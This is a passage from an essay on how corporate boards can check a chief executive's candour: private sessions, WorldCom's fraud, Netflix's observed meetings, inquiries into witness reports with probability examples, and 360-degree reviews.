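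The directors voted to remove Ebbers ten days after they first talked without him, following 19 months of loans that none of them had challenged. The timing doesn't prove that meeting without him sooner would have led them to remove him sooner, since the loans and the share price had both got worse. But several directors had had doubts for months, and his presence probably contributed to their silence.

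Still, the directors did not learn of the fraud by comparing what they knew, because none of them knew about the false accounting. They gave Ebbers five years to repay the loans and promised him $1.5 million a year for life. Sullivan, who had directed the false accounting, stayed in his job. The day after Ebbers officially resigned, a member of the audit committee bought a substantial amount of WorldCom stock, which suggests that the member did not suspect the accounts were false.

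Doubts that directors pool can also look better supported than they are. Three directors of the pump company may each have heard that operations is a mess, but if they all heard it from the head of finance over dinner, they have only one source.

### Hard questions in an empty chair's direction

A chief executive can fairly complain that directors save their hard questions until the person best placed to answer them has left. Suppose a director asks why a launch date moved. Nobody present knows, so the others guess, and within half an hour they think less of the chief executive because of that guess. Rock describes how an executive session can turn into an improvised appraisal that differs significantly from the board's formal one. A chief executive who hears only the conclusion cannot correct any factual errors behind it.

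The director who presides can prevent much of this by sending questions about the business back to the full board. They can ask about the launch date tomorrow, when the chief executive and the head of product are both present. The session should be kept for discussion that the chief executive's presence would inhibit, such as whether the last three explanations were true.

This division of labour does not help much when the directors doubt the chief executive's honesty. They can no longer settle a question of fact by asking the chief executive, and they can't settle it by asking one another, so they need to bring in somebody else.

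### Calling in the people who check

The obvious employees for directors to meet are those in control functions, departments such as internal audit, risk and compliance that check the rest of the company. Their job is to find problems, and they may have seen documents that no director would know to request. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors and with the outside auditor, the accounting firm that examines the company's published accounts.

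Under the NYSE manual's commentary, the audit committee must regularly review with the outside auditor any difficulties in the audit, including restrictions on access to information and significant disagreements with managers. The review should also cover the internal audit department's responsibilities, budget and staffing. These questions are useful even when the auditor has found no fraud, because the auditor can still report problems such as the finance department refusing to hand over the ledger.

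Regular sessions also protect the employees who attend them. If the head of internal audit meets the committee alone every quarter, nobody can infer much from any one meeting. But a compliance officer summoned for the first time in three years will have to explain the meeting to colleagues.

In the 2006 survey, all 81 respondents reported that their audit committees met privately with the outside auditor at least once a year, and 66 reported private meetings with the head of internal audit. Only 32 reported such meetings with the general counsel, and 17 with the chief compliance officer. Boards may have done mainly what the rules required, although some of these companies probably had no chief compliance officer.

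### How Cynthia Cooper reached the audit committee

WorldCom's directors normally heard about the company's finances from Sullivan. The board held four to six regular meetings a year. At each one, he spoke without notes for about half an hour, showed about 35 slides, and always answered questions in detail. The audit committee met for a total of three to five hours a year.

WorldCom's largest expense was the fees it paid other firms to carry its calls. In 2001 Sullivan's staff began moving part of this expense into the accounts for long-term investments such as equipment. A company subtracts an ordinary expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over several years, so the change made WorldCom look much more profitable than it was. It also inflated reported spending on equipment. For the last quarter of 2001, the board saw a figure of $1,785 million, when the company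 had spent $944 million. Beresford and colleagues found nothing in the board's papers that should have made a reasonable director suspect fraud, since even the false figures showed spending going down, as the board had asked.

Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit, which reported in most respects to Sullivan. He had screamed at her in March 2002 over an audit of the wireless business. In late May, a few weeks after Ebbers left, her team started an audit of investment spending earlier than planned. On 29 May a colleague explained part of a discrepancy as "prepaid capacity", which came to about $800 million a quarter. The auditors had apparently never heard of it. David Myers, the controller, questioned the point of the audit, and Sullivan asked Cooper to delay it, but she carried on. One of her managers, Gene Morse, got access to the computerised accounts and quickly found the entries, which stood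 out because they were huge round numbers.

Early in the audit Cooper took the matter to Bobbitt, apparently outside any scheduled meeting, and told him that Sullivan was resisting. She also told Farrell Malone of KPMG, which had just replaced Arthur Andersen as WorldCom's outside auditor. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before going to the full audit committee. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking who could justify the entries, and eventually reached Myers. He admitted that he had no support for them and said he wasn't going to create any.

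On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the committee for the rest of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. Sullivan defended the accounting, and some of the non-accountants present found his reasons plausible. Afterwards Bobbitt spoke to Myers alone, and Myers apologised and acknowledged that no accounting firm would accept the treatment. When Bobbitt asked about the year 2000, Myers told him about a different set of adjustments, worth over $2 billion, in which the company had drawn on money it had set aside for future bills.

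KPMG and Andersen both rejected Sullivan's accounting on 24 June. The company asked him to resign and, when he didn't, fired him. The next day WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of its expenses, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month. The investigators eventually found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries made since 1999.

The announcement came less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of "prepaid capacity." Cooper's persistence deserves much of the credit, but Bobbitt also played a part. He had already supported her department in its quarrels with Sullivan that year, which may be why she went to him. If Bobbitt had agreed to wait, Sullivan would have had more time to look for a justification. Sullivan had already told Cooper that senior managers planned to "clean up" some of the items in a restructuring.

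Regular private sessions with Cooper probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud in 2001, because she didn't yet know about the entries. The audit committee's duties already included talking to internal audit without managers present. But until early 2002 the department mostly audited operations and left the accounts to Andersen. It had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, against one for every 1,639 at other telephone companies. As far as the investigators could tell, no employee brought the department a concern about the accounting before April 2002, although a number of people in finance knew or suspected that something was wrong. The committee would have learned more by asking what her department did not examine, and who had decided that.

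A private session does little good if the person invited withholds what the committee needs to hear. WorldCom's managers had repeatedly refused Andersen access to the computerised ledger in which Morse later found the entries, and Andersen had privately rated the company a "maximum risk" client. The investigators found no evidence that Andersen told the committee either fact. Its 2001 report to the committee rated all the company's processes green, rather than yellow or red.

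The directors also nearly learned a useful fact from someone outside the control functions. For the board meeting on 23 May 2002, the chief operating officer, Ron Beaumont, had a slide that divided the $4.9 billion investment budget into $2.4 billion for operations and $2.5 billion labelled "Corporate", where the false entries were. Sullivan had told Beaumont to cut $1 billion, and Beaumont wanted the board to see that he had only half the budget to cut it from. He wasn't trying to expose anybody. Sullivan persuaded him to remove the breakdown and promised to raise the point with the new chief executive. If a director had asked Beaumont in private how the cuts were going, he might well have mentioned the $2.5 billion.

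## Visits, observed meetings and interviews with senior staff

A director who regularly talks to managers can ask someone like Ron Beaumont how the cuts are going without anyone wondering why. But the chief executive usually helps arrange this routine contact, and so has some control over whom directors meet and what they see.

Many directors have direct access to senior managers and seldom use it. *How well do corporate directors know senior management* (2014) reports a survey of more than 150 directors of North American public companies by Stanford Graduate School of Business and two partners. It found that 88.7% of them saw senior managers present to the full board at least three times a year, but only 28% met senior executives every quarter without the chief executive. Another 65% did so "when circumstances warrant", and 6.3% never did. Holding these meetings only when needed warns the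 chief executive, just as holding executive sessions only when needed does.

About 55% of the directors thought they understood senior executives' strengths and weaknesses very or extremely well, but most of their exposure to these executives came from formal presentations. The researchers were interested in how boards choose the next chief executive, not in how they check on the present one, which may explain why they advise directors to meet executives in their everyday work "with the approval of the CEO".

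### Site visits

On a site visit, a director can notice things that nobody thought to put in a board paper. At the pump company, a director might walk past a freezer full of pumps and ask what it is for. Bvalco's *Walking the Floors*, an opinion piece from a consultancy, recommends visiting branches and small business units as well as head office. Its example is payment protection insurance, which British banks mis-sold on a large scale, and it suggests that their boards probably did not fully understand how staff were selling it. Spending an afternoon with the sales staff might well have helped directors understand, but the piece offers no evidence of this.

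A chief executive can stage a director's visit without lying, by suggesting the best-run plant, agreeing a date two months away, filling the day with presentations and having the plant manager accompany the director throughout. The engineer who tested the batteries may be away on a training course that day.

Directors can make a visit harder to stage by choosing the site themselves, giving little notice and having lunch with people who don't manage anyone. They can also stay longer. One chair Hirt interviewed for Board Agenda said, "You can only be on message for about 90 minutes." Hirt thinks a single presentation mostly shows how well somebody presents, while repeated meetings reveal habits such as candour or defensiveness. He suggests watching for hesitation, unexplained delays and details that don't quite fit the official account.

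Even when nothing is staged or hidden, a visit mostly shows directors how the business runs. An engineer who knows a lot about batteries may have met the chief executive only twice. The chief executive's direct reports are the most likely to know whether their boss misleads colleagues, but they also have the most to lose by telling a director.

### Sitting in on management meetings

Directors of the streaming company Netflix can watch the chief executive's direct reports at work. *Netflix Approach to Governance* (Larcker and Tayan, 2018) describes three regular meetings that directors attended.

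| Meeting | Managers present | Frequency | Directors observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Staff | Top 7 executives | Monthly | 1 |
| E-Staff | Top 90 executives | Quarterly | 1 or 2 |
| Quarterly Business Review | Top 500 employees | Quarterly, over two days | 2 to 4 |

The directors were supposed to observe without joining in or influencing the discussion. Afterwards they could put questions to the chief executive or other executives, and tell the rest of the board what they had learned. Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, told Larcker and Tayan that he didn't want a meeting to be any different because directors were in the room. The rule deals well with the worry that staff will take a director's question as an order.

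Observed meetings appeal to a board with doubts mainly because the director hears what is said first-hand. Suppose the pump company's chief executive tells the senior team in March that the launch will slip, but tells the board in April that it is on schedule. A director who sat in on the March meeting can compare the two statements without asking any employee to take a risk.

Netflix's board papers offered a similar check. Before each board meeting, directors received a memo of 20 to 40 pages with links to the supporting analysis, and they could open any document on the company's shared internal systems. The top 90 executives received the same memo, and many of them had helped to write it. Dozens of people who might recognise a false statement would therefore see it, although one of them would still have to tell a director. At the pump company, a director with this access could have opened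 the test results behind the phrase "routine testing".

A chief executive who wants to hide something can still have the frank conversation the day before directors observe a meeting. One who tells different managers different things will probably do it one manager at a time, when no director is present.

The evidence that the practice improves oversight is thin. Larcker and Tayan interviewed Hastings, some of his senior executives and seven outside directors in early 2018, and the directors were overwhelmingly positive. But the interviewees had helped to build the system or had agreed to work within it, and the study didn't compare Netflix with similar companies. Hastings's original aim was to give directors enough confidence in the company's plans that they wouldn't sell it too cheaply, which is rather different from helping them to spot his failings. Larcker and Tayan leave open whether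 the practice leads to better decisions. It did not prevent Qwikster, a failed plan to split off the DVD business. Netflix's shares fell 19% on the announcement and by as much as 70% over the following year.

Netflix's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, as amended in July 2025, still allow directors to "attend and observe management leadership meetings". Directors are also expected to attend board meetings. Bloomberg's *Netflix Director Jay Hoag Fails to Win Reelection to Board* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Netflix's shareholders voted against re-electing a director who had attended two of the previous year's four board meetings.

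### Directors assigned to hear from the workforce

British boards engage with employees further down the company. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, they should do this through a director appointed from the workforce, a formal workforce panel, a designated non-executive director, or a combination of these. A board that uses another method should explain why it works. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, checks a sample of 100 companies' annual reports each year.

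About 60 of the 100 companies had a designated director, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), but 16 did not say whether that director had engaged with any employees. Across the sample, 75 companies reported face-to-face contact between directors and the workforce, but only 25 gave any detail of what people talked about or what feedback the directors received.

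Some of this contact evidently does good. The FRC's 2024 review reports that a sales team at the engineering company Spirax-Sarco complained about layers of approval, and the company then changed its rules on who could authorise what. The designated director of Associated British Foods met shop assistants in Chicago, factory staff in Australia and a union representative. The union representative is a particularly good choice, because managers normally have no say in who holds that job.

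Managers can shape these sessions by setting the agenda. The medical device company Smith+Nephew held five "listening sessions" with directors in 2024, and its annual report cites progress on the 12-Point Plan as one of the subjects. That sounds like a subject management would have picked, though employees may have been blunt about it.

Directors also tend to pass what employees tell them back to managers. In reporting the outcome of their engagement, three companies in the 2025 sample said the board had summarised the issues and passed them to management with suggested action points. This is right for a complaint about approvals or pay scales. A complaint about the chief executive would need to go elsewhere, and a designated director should work out where before the first one arrives.

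The FRC insists that boards do some of the listening themselves. In its 2024 review, the FRC said a board can delegate this work to non-executive directors or a board committee, but not to senior managers, and cannot rely only on surveys. It also suggested that employees might speak more honestly to a director they had nominated, but no company in that year's sample had a director elected by the workforce.

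The annual reports don't show how well any of this works. In *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the FRC complained that companies too often describe what their boards discussed and decided but not what difference it made.

### Other executives on the board

A board can also give seats to executives besides the chief executive, such as the head of finance. These executives see the chief executive at work every day and attend board meetings by right. If the chief executive blames a bad quarter on the sales team, an executive director who knows that the chief executive set the prices can correct the story. The seat also gives them some protection, because a chief executive can usually sack a manager but cannot alone remove a fellow director from the board.

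At most companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, the chief executive is the only inside director. Chief Executive's *Some Boards can be too Independent, Research Says* puts the share at 73%, up from 41% in 2000. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) puts it at more than half and calls such boards "lone-insider boards".

Zorn and colleagues compared companies with and without such boards. Posner (2017), who summarised the study for a law firm's blog, reports that it covered 2003 to 2014 and found large differences:

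- lone-insider chief executives received about 81% more pay than their peers, or an extra $4.6 million a year;
- they earned $7.39 million more than the average of the next four executives, against a gap of $4.4 million elsewhere;
- their companies were 27% more likely to commit financial misconduct;
- profits were roughly 10% lower.

The 27% is a relative increase. If 40 in every 1,000 companies with other insiders on the board had committed misconduct, about 51 in every 1,000 companies with lone-insider boards would have done so.

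### Why the correlations don't settle the matter

Inside directors may keep the chief executive honest by telling the other directors what is going on, but a powerful chief executive could also produce the same figures. Someone who can get an extra $4.6 million a year out of a board can probably also keep potential rivals off it. The chief executive's power would then explain both the high pay and the absence of rivals, and adding the head of finance to the board would change little.

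Zorn and colleagues tried to address this problem with two-stage least squares. In this method, researchers look for something that affects who sits on the board but has no other connection with pay, profits or misconduct. They then use only the differences in board membership that it predicts. Such a factor is hard to find, because almost anything that shapes a board may also shape the company in other ways. The paper describes its results as associations.

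The measure of misconduct is also imperfect. Posner explains that the study counted material cases in which a company told investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. This includes only cases that somebody discovered, so a board that is good at finding false accounts could look worse than one that never notices them.

In the study, coverage by stock analysts and ownership by large investors were associated with smaller problems of excess pay and poor performance at companies with lone-insider boards, but not with less misconduct. On boards with other insiders, this outside scrutiny seemed to make matters worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information always helps.

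A board seat doesn't make an executive honest, either. WorldCom's Scott Sullivan was a director, and he presented the false figures to the board himself. Even if inside directors do improve oversight, they have a vote and a permanent seat at board meetings, so the study can't show that a director would learn as much from lunch with a manager who has neither.

### From a doubt to an inquiry

Hirt thinks what directors learn informally should lead to sharper questions in the boardroom. That works for a late launch or a weak sales plan, but when directors doubt the chief executive's honesty, they are still relying on the chief executive for the answer.

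Suppose the pump company's head of product tells a director that she is going ahead without a second cold test because the chief executive told her the head of safety had agreed to skip it. A month later, the head of safety tells another director that he never agreed to this. In an executive session, the two directors compare what they were told. It could be a misunderstanding, but a third director remembers something similar from last year. The board now needs to find out what happened and whether it happens often.

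The independent directors should first agree on who will investigate and on a question that evidence can answer, such as whether the chief executive has knowingly told colleagues or the board things that were untrue. If they ask whether the chief executive is a good leader, everybody will air their grievances. Two or three directors can do the work, preferably as a committee that the board has openly set up, since the chief executive may otherwise have a claim to read what the directors' lawyers write.

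### Whom to interview

The committee should begin by listing the events: the conversation about the cold test, last year's incident, and the board paper that called the launch on schedule. It should note beside each one who was in the room, on the call or copied into the emails, then interview the people whose names come up most often.

This brings in people who would probably have been overlooked, such as the assistant who took notes and the engineer who ran the test, and leaves out a well-known critic of the chief executive who was abroad at the time. It also prevents the chief executive from making the selection, since he or she might choose agreeable people.

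Former employees belong on the list too. They no longer depend on the chief executive for pay, and some may have left because of what they saw. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Dangers of lone insider boards* says that talented executives sometimes leave because they are unhappy with a chief executive's performance, judgement or ethics. Others leave with a grudge, so the committee should check their accounts like anyone else's.

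The committee should also hear from people who are likely to defend the chief executive, if they were there. They may know of an innocent explanation. Without them, the committee also can't tell whether it has heard from three unhappy managers out of three or three out of ten.

### What to ask, and in what order

The committee should interview each person alone. WorldCom's controller, David Myers, was frank with the audit committee's chair once the two were alone. If it can, the committee should hold the interviews within a day or two of each other, before people start comparing stories. One director can ask the questions while another takes notes.

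Interviewers shouldn't reveal what others have said. A director who asks "Did you know that he lied to the head of safety?" tells the witness what has been alleged and implies that it is true. It is better to ask what happened at the meeting on 3 March, who was there and what the chief executive said, as closely as the person can remember. The director can then ask whether anything written at the time bears on it, such as an email, a calendar entry or a message to a spouse about the day.

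Opinions should come last in an interview, because a manager who has told two directors "He's a liar" will tend to remember events that support the claim, whether or not it is true. Documents matter because memories fade and people disagree in good faith about what happened. In the Post Office case, a note made on the day would have been worth more than Crichton's and Vennells's conflicting memories of what Crichton had said.

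An interviewer can't honestly promise that nobody will learn what a witness said. Many employees will be afraid to talk for this reason, so the board should think about how to protect them before inviting them in.

For every claim, the interviewer should ask, "How do you know?" Suppose the heads of finance, sales and personnel all say that the chief executive lied about the cold test. The head of personnel heard it from the head of sales, who heard it from the head of finance, who heard it from the head of safety. All three reports rest on one first-hand account, so the committee should go back to the head of safety and look for the emails.

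### How much are three reports worth?

The difference between three sources and one is larger than it may seem. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose the directors start with a 20% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board. Suppose also that 80% of managers would report having seen this if it were true, and 20% would report it if it were false, because of misunderstandings, grudges and honest mistakes.

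Now imagine 1,000 boards in this position. The chief executive misleads 200 of them and is honest with the other 800.

| Independent reports | Misled boards that get them | Other boards that get them | Chance that the chief executive misleads the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Two | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Three | 102 | 6 | 94% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four. Three reports raise the odds to ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1, which is a chance of about 94%.

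If the second and third managers are only repeating what the first one told them, the board should still put the probability that the story is true at 50%. They would pass the story on whether or not it was true, so their reports add no evidence. A director who treated the three reports as independent would be almost certain of something that is only 50% likely. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023 with a memo by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, much of which came from one colleague.

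Reports can also fail to be independent even when each manager describes a different event, because the managers may share a motive. Independence here means that, whether or not the chief executive is honest, one manager's complaint doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three managers have agreed to get rid of the chief executive and would all complain regardless of the truth. All three would then complain to about 112 of the 200 misled boards and about 86 of the other 800. After three complaints, the chance that the chief executive is misleading the board would be about 57%, compared with 94% if collusion is ruled out.

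Evidence from outside the group can restore much of the committee's lost confidence. For example, the committee might find an email that the three managers couldn't have arranged, and that is also four times as likely to exist if the chief executive is misleading the board. Finding it would bring the chance that the chief executive is misleading the board back up to about 84%.

Managers who don't complain also provide evidence. Suppose the committee starts with a 20% chance that there is a problem, and all ten direct reports are equally well placed to see it. They are nervous, so each would speak up 40% of the time if the problem were real and 10% if it weren't. Each complaint multiplies the odds of a problem by four, and each failure to complain multiplies them by two-thirds (60% divided by 90%). One manager's failure to complain has little effect, but seven have a large one. If three managers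 complain and seven don't, the chance of a problem is about 48%. A committee that interviewed only the three who complained would put it at 94%.

Denials from seven managers would count for much less if none of them had been in a position to see anything. This is another reason to choose witnesses by the events they attended.

### Rivals and allies

A manager who wants the chief executive's job has a reason to complain about the chief executive even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the head of finance wants the job, and would accuse the chief executive of misleading the board 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The accusation is weak evidence, because the head of finance would probably have made it anyway. It multiplies the odds that the chief executive misled the board by only 1.5, which raises the board's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

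Criticism of the chief executive is much stronger evidence when it comes from a reluctant ally than from an eager rival. Suppose the head of sales owes her career to him. If he misleads the board, there is a 30% chance she would admit it, and if he doesn't, there is a 2% chance she would say he does. Her admission multiplies the odds by 15, which raises the board's estimate of the probability that he misleads it from 20% to about 79%. The committee will hear from her only if it invites her.

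The same reasoning applies to parts of an interview. If the rival concedes that the chief executive corrected a false statement the next morning, the committee can probably believe it.

Biased witnesses are more useful when their interests conflict and they can back up what they say. Suppose ten emails bear on the cold test, and six look bad for the chief executive while four look good. Two rivals of the chief executive would both bring the same six, so the second would add nothing. A rival and an ally would bring all ten. They don't have to be fair-minded, as long as both know where the emails are and neither can forge them.

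Conflicting accounts are less useful without documents. If a rival says that the chief executive lies constantly and an ally says that he never does, the committee has learned little. It can learn more by putting each person's specific points to the other, without naming the source, and asking what is wrong with those points. A rival who has exaggerated will then have to defend particular dates and meetings.

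Directors can't rely on managers with opposed interests to expose each other when both have something to hide. If the heads of finance and sales both helped to put a misleading figure in the board paper, neither will mention it, however much they dislike each other.

### Hearing the chief executive

The chief executive should have a chance to answer before the board decides anything that it can't easily reverse. This is fairer to him and also helps the board, since he may know something that changes its conclusions. For example, he might produce an email in which the head of safety wrote, "Fine, skip the second test." The head of safety has presumably forgotten it, or has not been truthful himself. The board could then put very little weight on the most important first-hand account, or on any report that repeated it.

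Before this conversation the committee should make sure that nobody can delete emails and messages. It should then put specific events to the chief executive, with dates, documents and statements. The chief executive can respond to "You told the board on 9 April that the launch was on schedule, and here is your message of 2 April saying that it wasn't", which points to a document instead of a colleague. A general complaint such as "Several people feel that you aren't straight with them" is impossible to answer and will start a search for those people.

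Some events will identify the source however they are described, because only one other person was present. The committee must then drop the point, find a document that proves it separately, or ask the witness for permission to raise it. If it has neither a document nor permission, it should be cautious about relying on the point, since the chief executive has had no chance to reply.

The reply needs checking like anyone else's account, but checking it shouldn't take long. At WorldCom, two accounting firms rejected Sullivan's defence within four days. If the chief executive poses an immediate danger, for example by being likely to destroy records or ship faulty pumps, the board can suspend them first and hear their reply afterwards.

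### When outside lawyers should take over

Two directors taking notes can find out who said what about a cold test. They should hand over to outside lawyers if they find a possible crime, false accounts or danger to the public, because an amateur interview can spoil evidence that a court or regulator will later want. They should also hand over if directors approved the conduct or may have to testify about it. A board that expects to dismiss a chief executive who will contest the dismissal also needs lawyers early, while it can still fill gaps in the record.

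The independent directors should choose the firm, because the company's usual lawyers may depend on the chief executive for future work and the general counsel often reports to the chief executive. Netflix's guidelines let the board and its committees hire advisers at the company's expense "without first consulting or obtaining approval from Netflix's management". Without such a clause, a committee could need a purchase order from the finance department, which might reveal a secret inquiry.

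Bringing in lawyers too early also causes problems. The lawyers work for the committee or the company, not the employee, and must say so at the start of each interview. A manager who would have talked freely to a director may then ask for a lawyer too. By the second day, most of the senior team will know that something is going on.

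## 360-degree reviews of the chief executive

A board can use a 360-degree review to ask all of the chief executive's direct reports about him every year, which makes the senior team less likely to notice when the board has doubts about him. A chief executive has no peers inside the company, and his only superiors are the directors, so most of what the board learns from the review will come from his subordinates. Managers can also criticise a chief executive in writing outside a review, as Mira Murati of OpenAI did with Sam Altman in 2022, but the board sees that criticism only if somebody passes it on.

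### How many boards ask the staff

Most boards evaluate the chief executive in some way, but many don't ask the people who work for him. Becker's Hospital Review's *12 key thoughts and metrics on CEO performance evaluation*, an undated article, reports a survey in which only 30% of organisations took feedback from executives one level below the chief executive. Board members gave feedback at 94% of organisations, and 68% had the chief executive assess himself. Organisations gathered views most often in an executive session (76%), followed by questionnaires (46%) and informal discussions (44%). The share using full 360-degree reviews is probably below 30%, because that figure would also include boards that only telephoned two senior managers.

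More recent surveys cover related aspects of chief executive evaluation. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reported that 10% of companies had never evaluated their chief executive, and that nearly a third of chief executives thought their own evaluation was ineffective. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), about 54% of 173 respondents said their board's scrutiny of the chief executive's performance had increased over three years, and about 1% said it had decreased. But closer scrutiny need not involve consulting employees, since a board can also ask harder questions about profits.

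### How a board runs one

The independent directors should commission the review and choose an outside firm to collect the answers. NACD's *Applying Board and CEO Evaluations to Improve the Relationship* (2025) suggests that the compensation committee, which sets the chief executive's pay, work with the chair or lead independent director to add questions about behaviour to the annual evaluation. If the chief executive is also the chair, the lead independent director has to work with the committee.

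The board should ask every direct report to take part, so that it doesn't have to choose among them. Below that level it needs a rule for choosing people, such as inviting everyone who has presented to the board this year, or thirty managers drawn at random. Bridgespan (2016), a consultancy for nonprofits, describes a review of chief executive Joe Spaulding that included junior and senior staff, board members and outsiders. The whole board received a summary and used it in his annual performance discussion. Spaulding said that hearing from so many groups had "made a lasting impression" on him. His comment is encouraging, but he was the person under review, and it doesn't show whether the board learned anything new.

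A questionnaire costs little and produces ratings that a board can compare from year to year, but only an interviewer can follow up an answer by asking "How do you know?" When a chief executive has only six or ten direct reports, there is little reason not to interview them all and send the questionnaire to the larger group below them.

Review questions should go to people who can answer them, and staff would know better than the board or the chief executive how good their relationship with the chief executive is. ASAE's *CEO Assessment Sample* (2025), from an American body for people who run associations, is an example of a finished report, with marks out of five from the board and the chief executive. On whether the chief executive has a good relationship with the staff, with open communication, respect and trust, the board gives 4.33 and the chief executive gives 3.00.

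The outside firm should keep the raw answers. The directors in charge need the spread of marks on each question and the comments, with any details that identify the writer removed. The chief executive needs the main themes and enough examples to act on. If he is also a director, he may claim a right to see more, so it is wise to have him agree in writing beforehand not to see the raw answers.

The annual evaluation usually also decides pay, which tends to get most of the attention. According to Saylor Academy's *CEO Performance Evaluation*, boards that are short of time often skip the chief executive's development and set objectives through the pay review instead. Those objectives are mostly short-term financial targets, so the chief executive gets little feedback on their behavior.

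Directors also forget what they agreed. In a Nasdaq survey of 701 directors, chief executives, other executives and governance professionals, 42% said they had a formal process for recording and tracking action items (Morrison 2026, *Survey Highlights Opportunities to Enhance Board Materials & Practices*). A board without one may tell the chief executive to be more candid with his colleagues and have no arrangement for checking six months later whether he has been.

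An anonymous low mark is a poor reason to dismiss anyone, because nobody can question the reviewer about it. It does justify starting an inquiry into particular events, and the firm can ask the people who gave low marks whether they would speak to a director.

### Six direct reports, two low marks

Suppose the pump company's chief executive has six direct reports: the heads of product, safety, finance, sales, operations and personnel. Each rates him out of five for candour. The heads of product and safety give him 2, and the other four give him 5.

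Four of the six reviewers gave him a 5, and the two who worked with him on the cold test gave him a 2. His average is 4.0, the same as if all six had given him a 4, but a board would want to treat those two results very differently. Six 4s would suggest that he is a little guarded with everybody, while his actual scores suggest that the two people from the cold test don't believe what he tells them.

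Averaging over more people and more qualities makes the two low marks even harder to see. If nine outside directors also give him 5 and the report pools all fifteen answers, his mark for candour rises to 4.6. If the report then combines candour with nine other qualities on which he averages 4.5, his overall mark is 4.5, which gives no sign of the disagreement.

The comments explain the marks. The head of product writes, "He told me safety had agreed to skip the second cold test, and they hadn't." The head of safety writes, "Twice this year I've learned from colleagues that I had agreed to something." Both describe the same conduct, from different sides, and the committee can check them against emails. It should also check whether they overlap. If the cold test is one of the head of safety's two occasions, the board has heard about two events, not three.

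The chief executive could work out who wrote the comments in about a minute, because he knows whom he told about the cold test. Removing the comments would only partly hide the writers' identities. Six people make 15 possible pairs, but only six pairs remain if he rules out the heads of sales and personnel. If the report mentions the cold test in any form, only one pair remains.

Sometimes the average alone can reveal how one person rated the chief executive. Suppose that last year he had five direct reports, who all gave him 5, and a sixth has since joined. If the average falls to 4.5, the newcomer most likely gave him a 2. The board averages in ASAE's sample include 4.67, 4.33 and 2.33, which are consistent with three raters, in which case 4.67 can only mean two 5s and a 4. A firm can refuse to report on groups of fewer than five people, but that rule would still allow it to report the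 average from the six direct reports.

The chief executive may also guess wrong. If he argued with the head of finance in February, he may decide that the head of finance is one of the two, and so punish somebody who gave him a 5.

The firm could instead write that "more than one respondent" described him misreporting a colleague's position. This protects the pair a little better, but he can't easily answer such a vague charge, and he will probably still think of the cold test. Unless the firm uses a survey method that gives respondents deniability, the directors may do best to tell him nothing about the marks for candour until they have a document to cite instead.

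### The same opinions under different management

The board gets a complete account of reviewers' opinions only if the independent directors control each step of the review. The same opinions can produce quite different results when somebody else controls the process.

| Who controls what | What happens | Candour mark the board sees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors control everything | All six answer freely | 4.0, with the four 5s and two 2s visible |
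| The chief executive picks the respondents | He leaves out the heads of product and safety | 5.0 |
| The head of personnel collects the answers | The two critics expect her to recognise them, so they give 4 | 4.7 |
| The head of personnel writes the summary | She gives the average and adds that some colleagues would like more communication | 4.0, with nothing to show the split |
| The chief executive approves the questions | He replaces candour with "communicates an inspiring vision" | None |

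The review can be skewed even if nobody is dishonest. A chief executive who suggests reviewers from among the people he works with most closely will tend to leave out those he has fallen out with. The head of personnel depends on him for her pay, and he can ask her in the corridor how the review is going. She is also one of the six people the board wants to hear from, so she would be collecting her own answers along with everyone else's.

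### Do people mark differently when something depends on it?

The research on these questions covers ordinary managers and employees, or students playing those roles. The findings may not apply to a chief executive, who has more power over his raters than most managers do and no boss who sees him every day.

People generally give higher marks when pay or promotion depends on them. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Marks that fed into decisions such as pay were about a third of a standard deviation higher than marks for research or staff development. (The standard deviation measures how widely marks spread. If it were 0.9 on a five-point scale, the difference would be 0.3 of a point.)

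The difference was 0.40 standard deviations when bosses rated their subordinates, but only 0.09 when subordinates rated their bosses. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a chief executive's direct reports. Taken at face value, it means a board can tell them their answers may affect his pay without getting much kinder answers.

The comparison rested on only 19 studies, and Jawahar and Williams call it tentative. The 0.09 is the difference between two sets of marks, either of which could be wrong. Subordinates who are afraid of their boss may flatter him whatever the review is for. When the review affects his pay, some may mark a bad boss down while others mark him up, and an average would hide both.

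It is better for the board to tell staff at the start that it will mainly use their answers to help the chief executive improve, but will follow up anything that suggests dishonesty. If it said the review was only for his development and then used it to cut his pay, his direct reports wouldn't believe the board the following year. Jawahar and Williams consider a similar tactic in ordinary appraisals and call it "a one-time solution at best", and at worst dishonest.

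The wording of the scale may matter too. The effect of purpose was 0.34 with ordinary rating scales and 0.03 with scales that describe the behaviour each mark stands for. Only two studies used such descriptions, and the difference was not statistically significant, but they are easy to try. For candour, a board could define a 2 as "has more than once told me something important that he knew was untrue".

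There is less evidence on raters who have to face the person they rate. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated the clerical work of a fictitious subordinate. When the work was poor, students who expected to deliver the feedback themselves rated it more leniently. So did students who had seen the subordinate's self-assessment, and students in both situations were the most lenient. The students had nothing to fear from a fictitious subordinate, so the effect might be larger when managers rate a chief executive who can end their careers, but the experiment didn't test this. The results do suggest an easy precaution, which is to collect everyone else's answers before circulating the chief executive's self-assessment.

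### Do the people reviewed get better?

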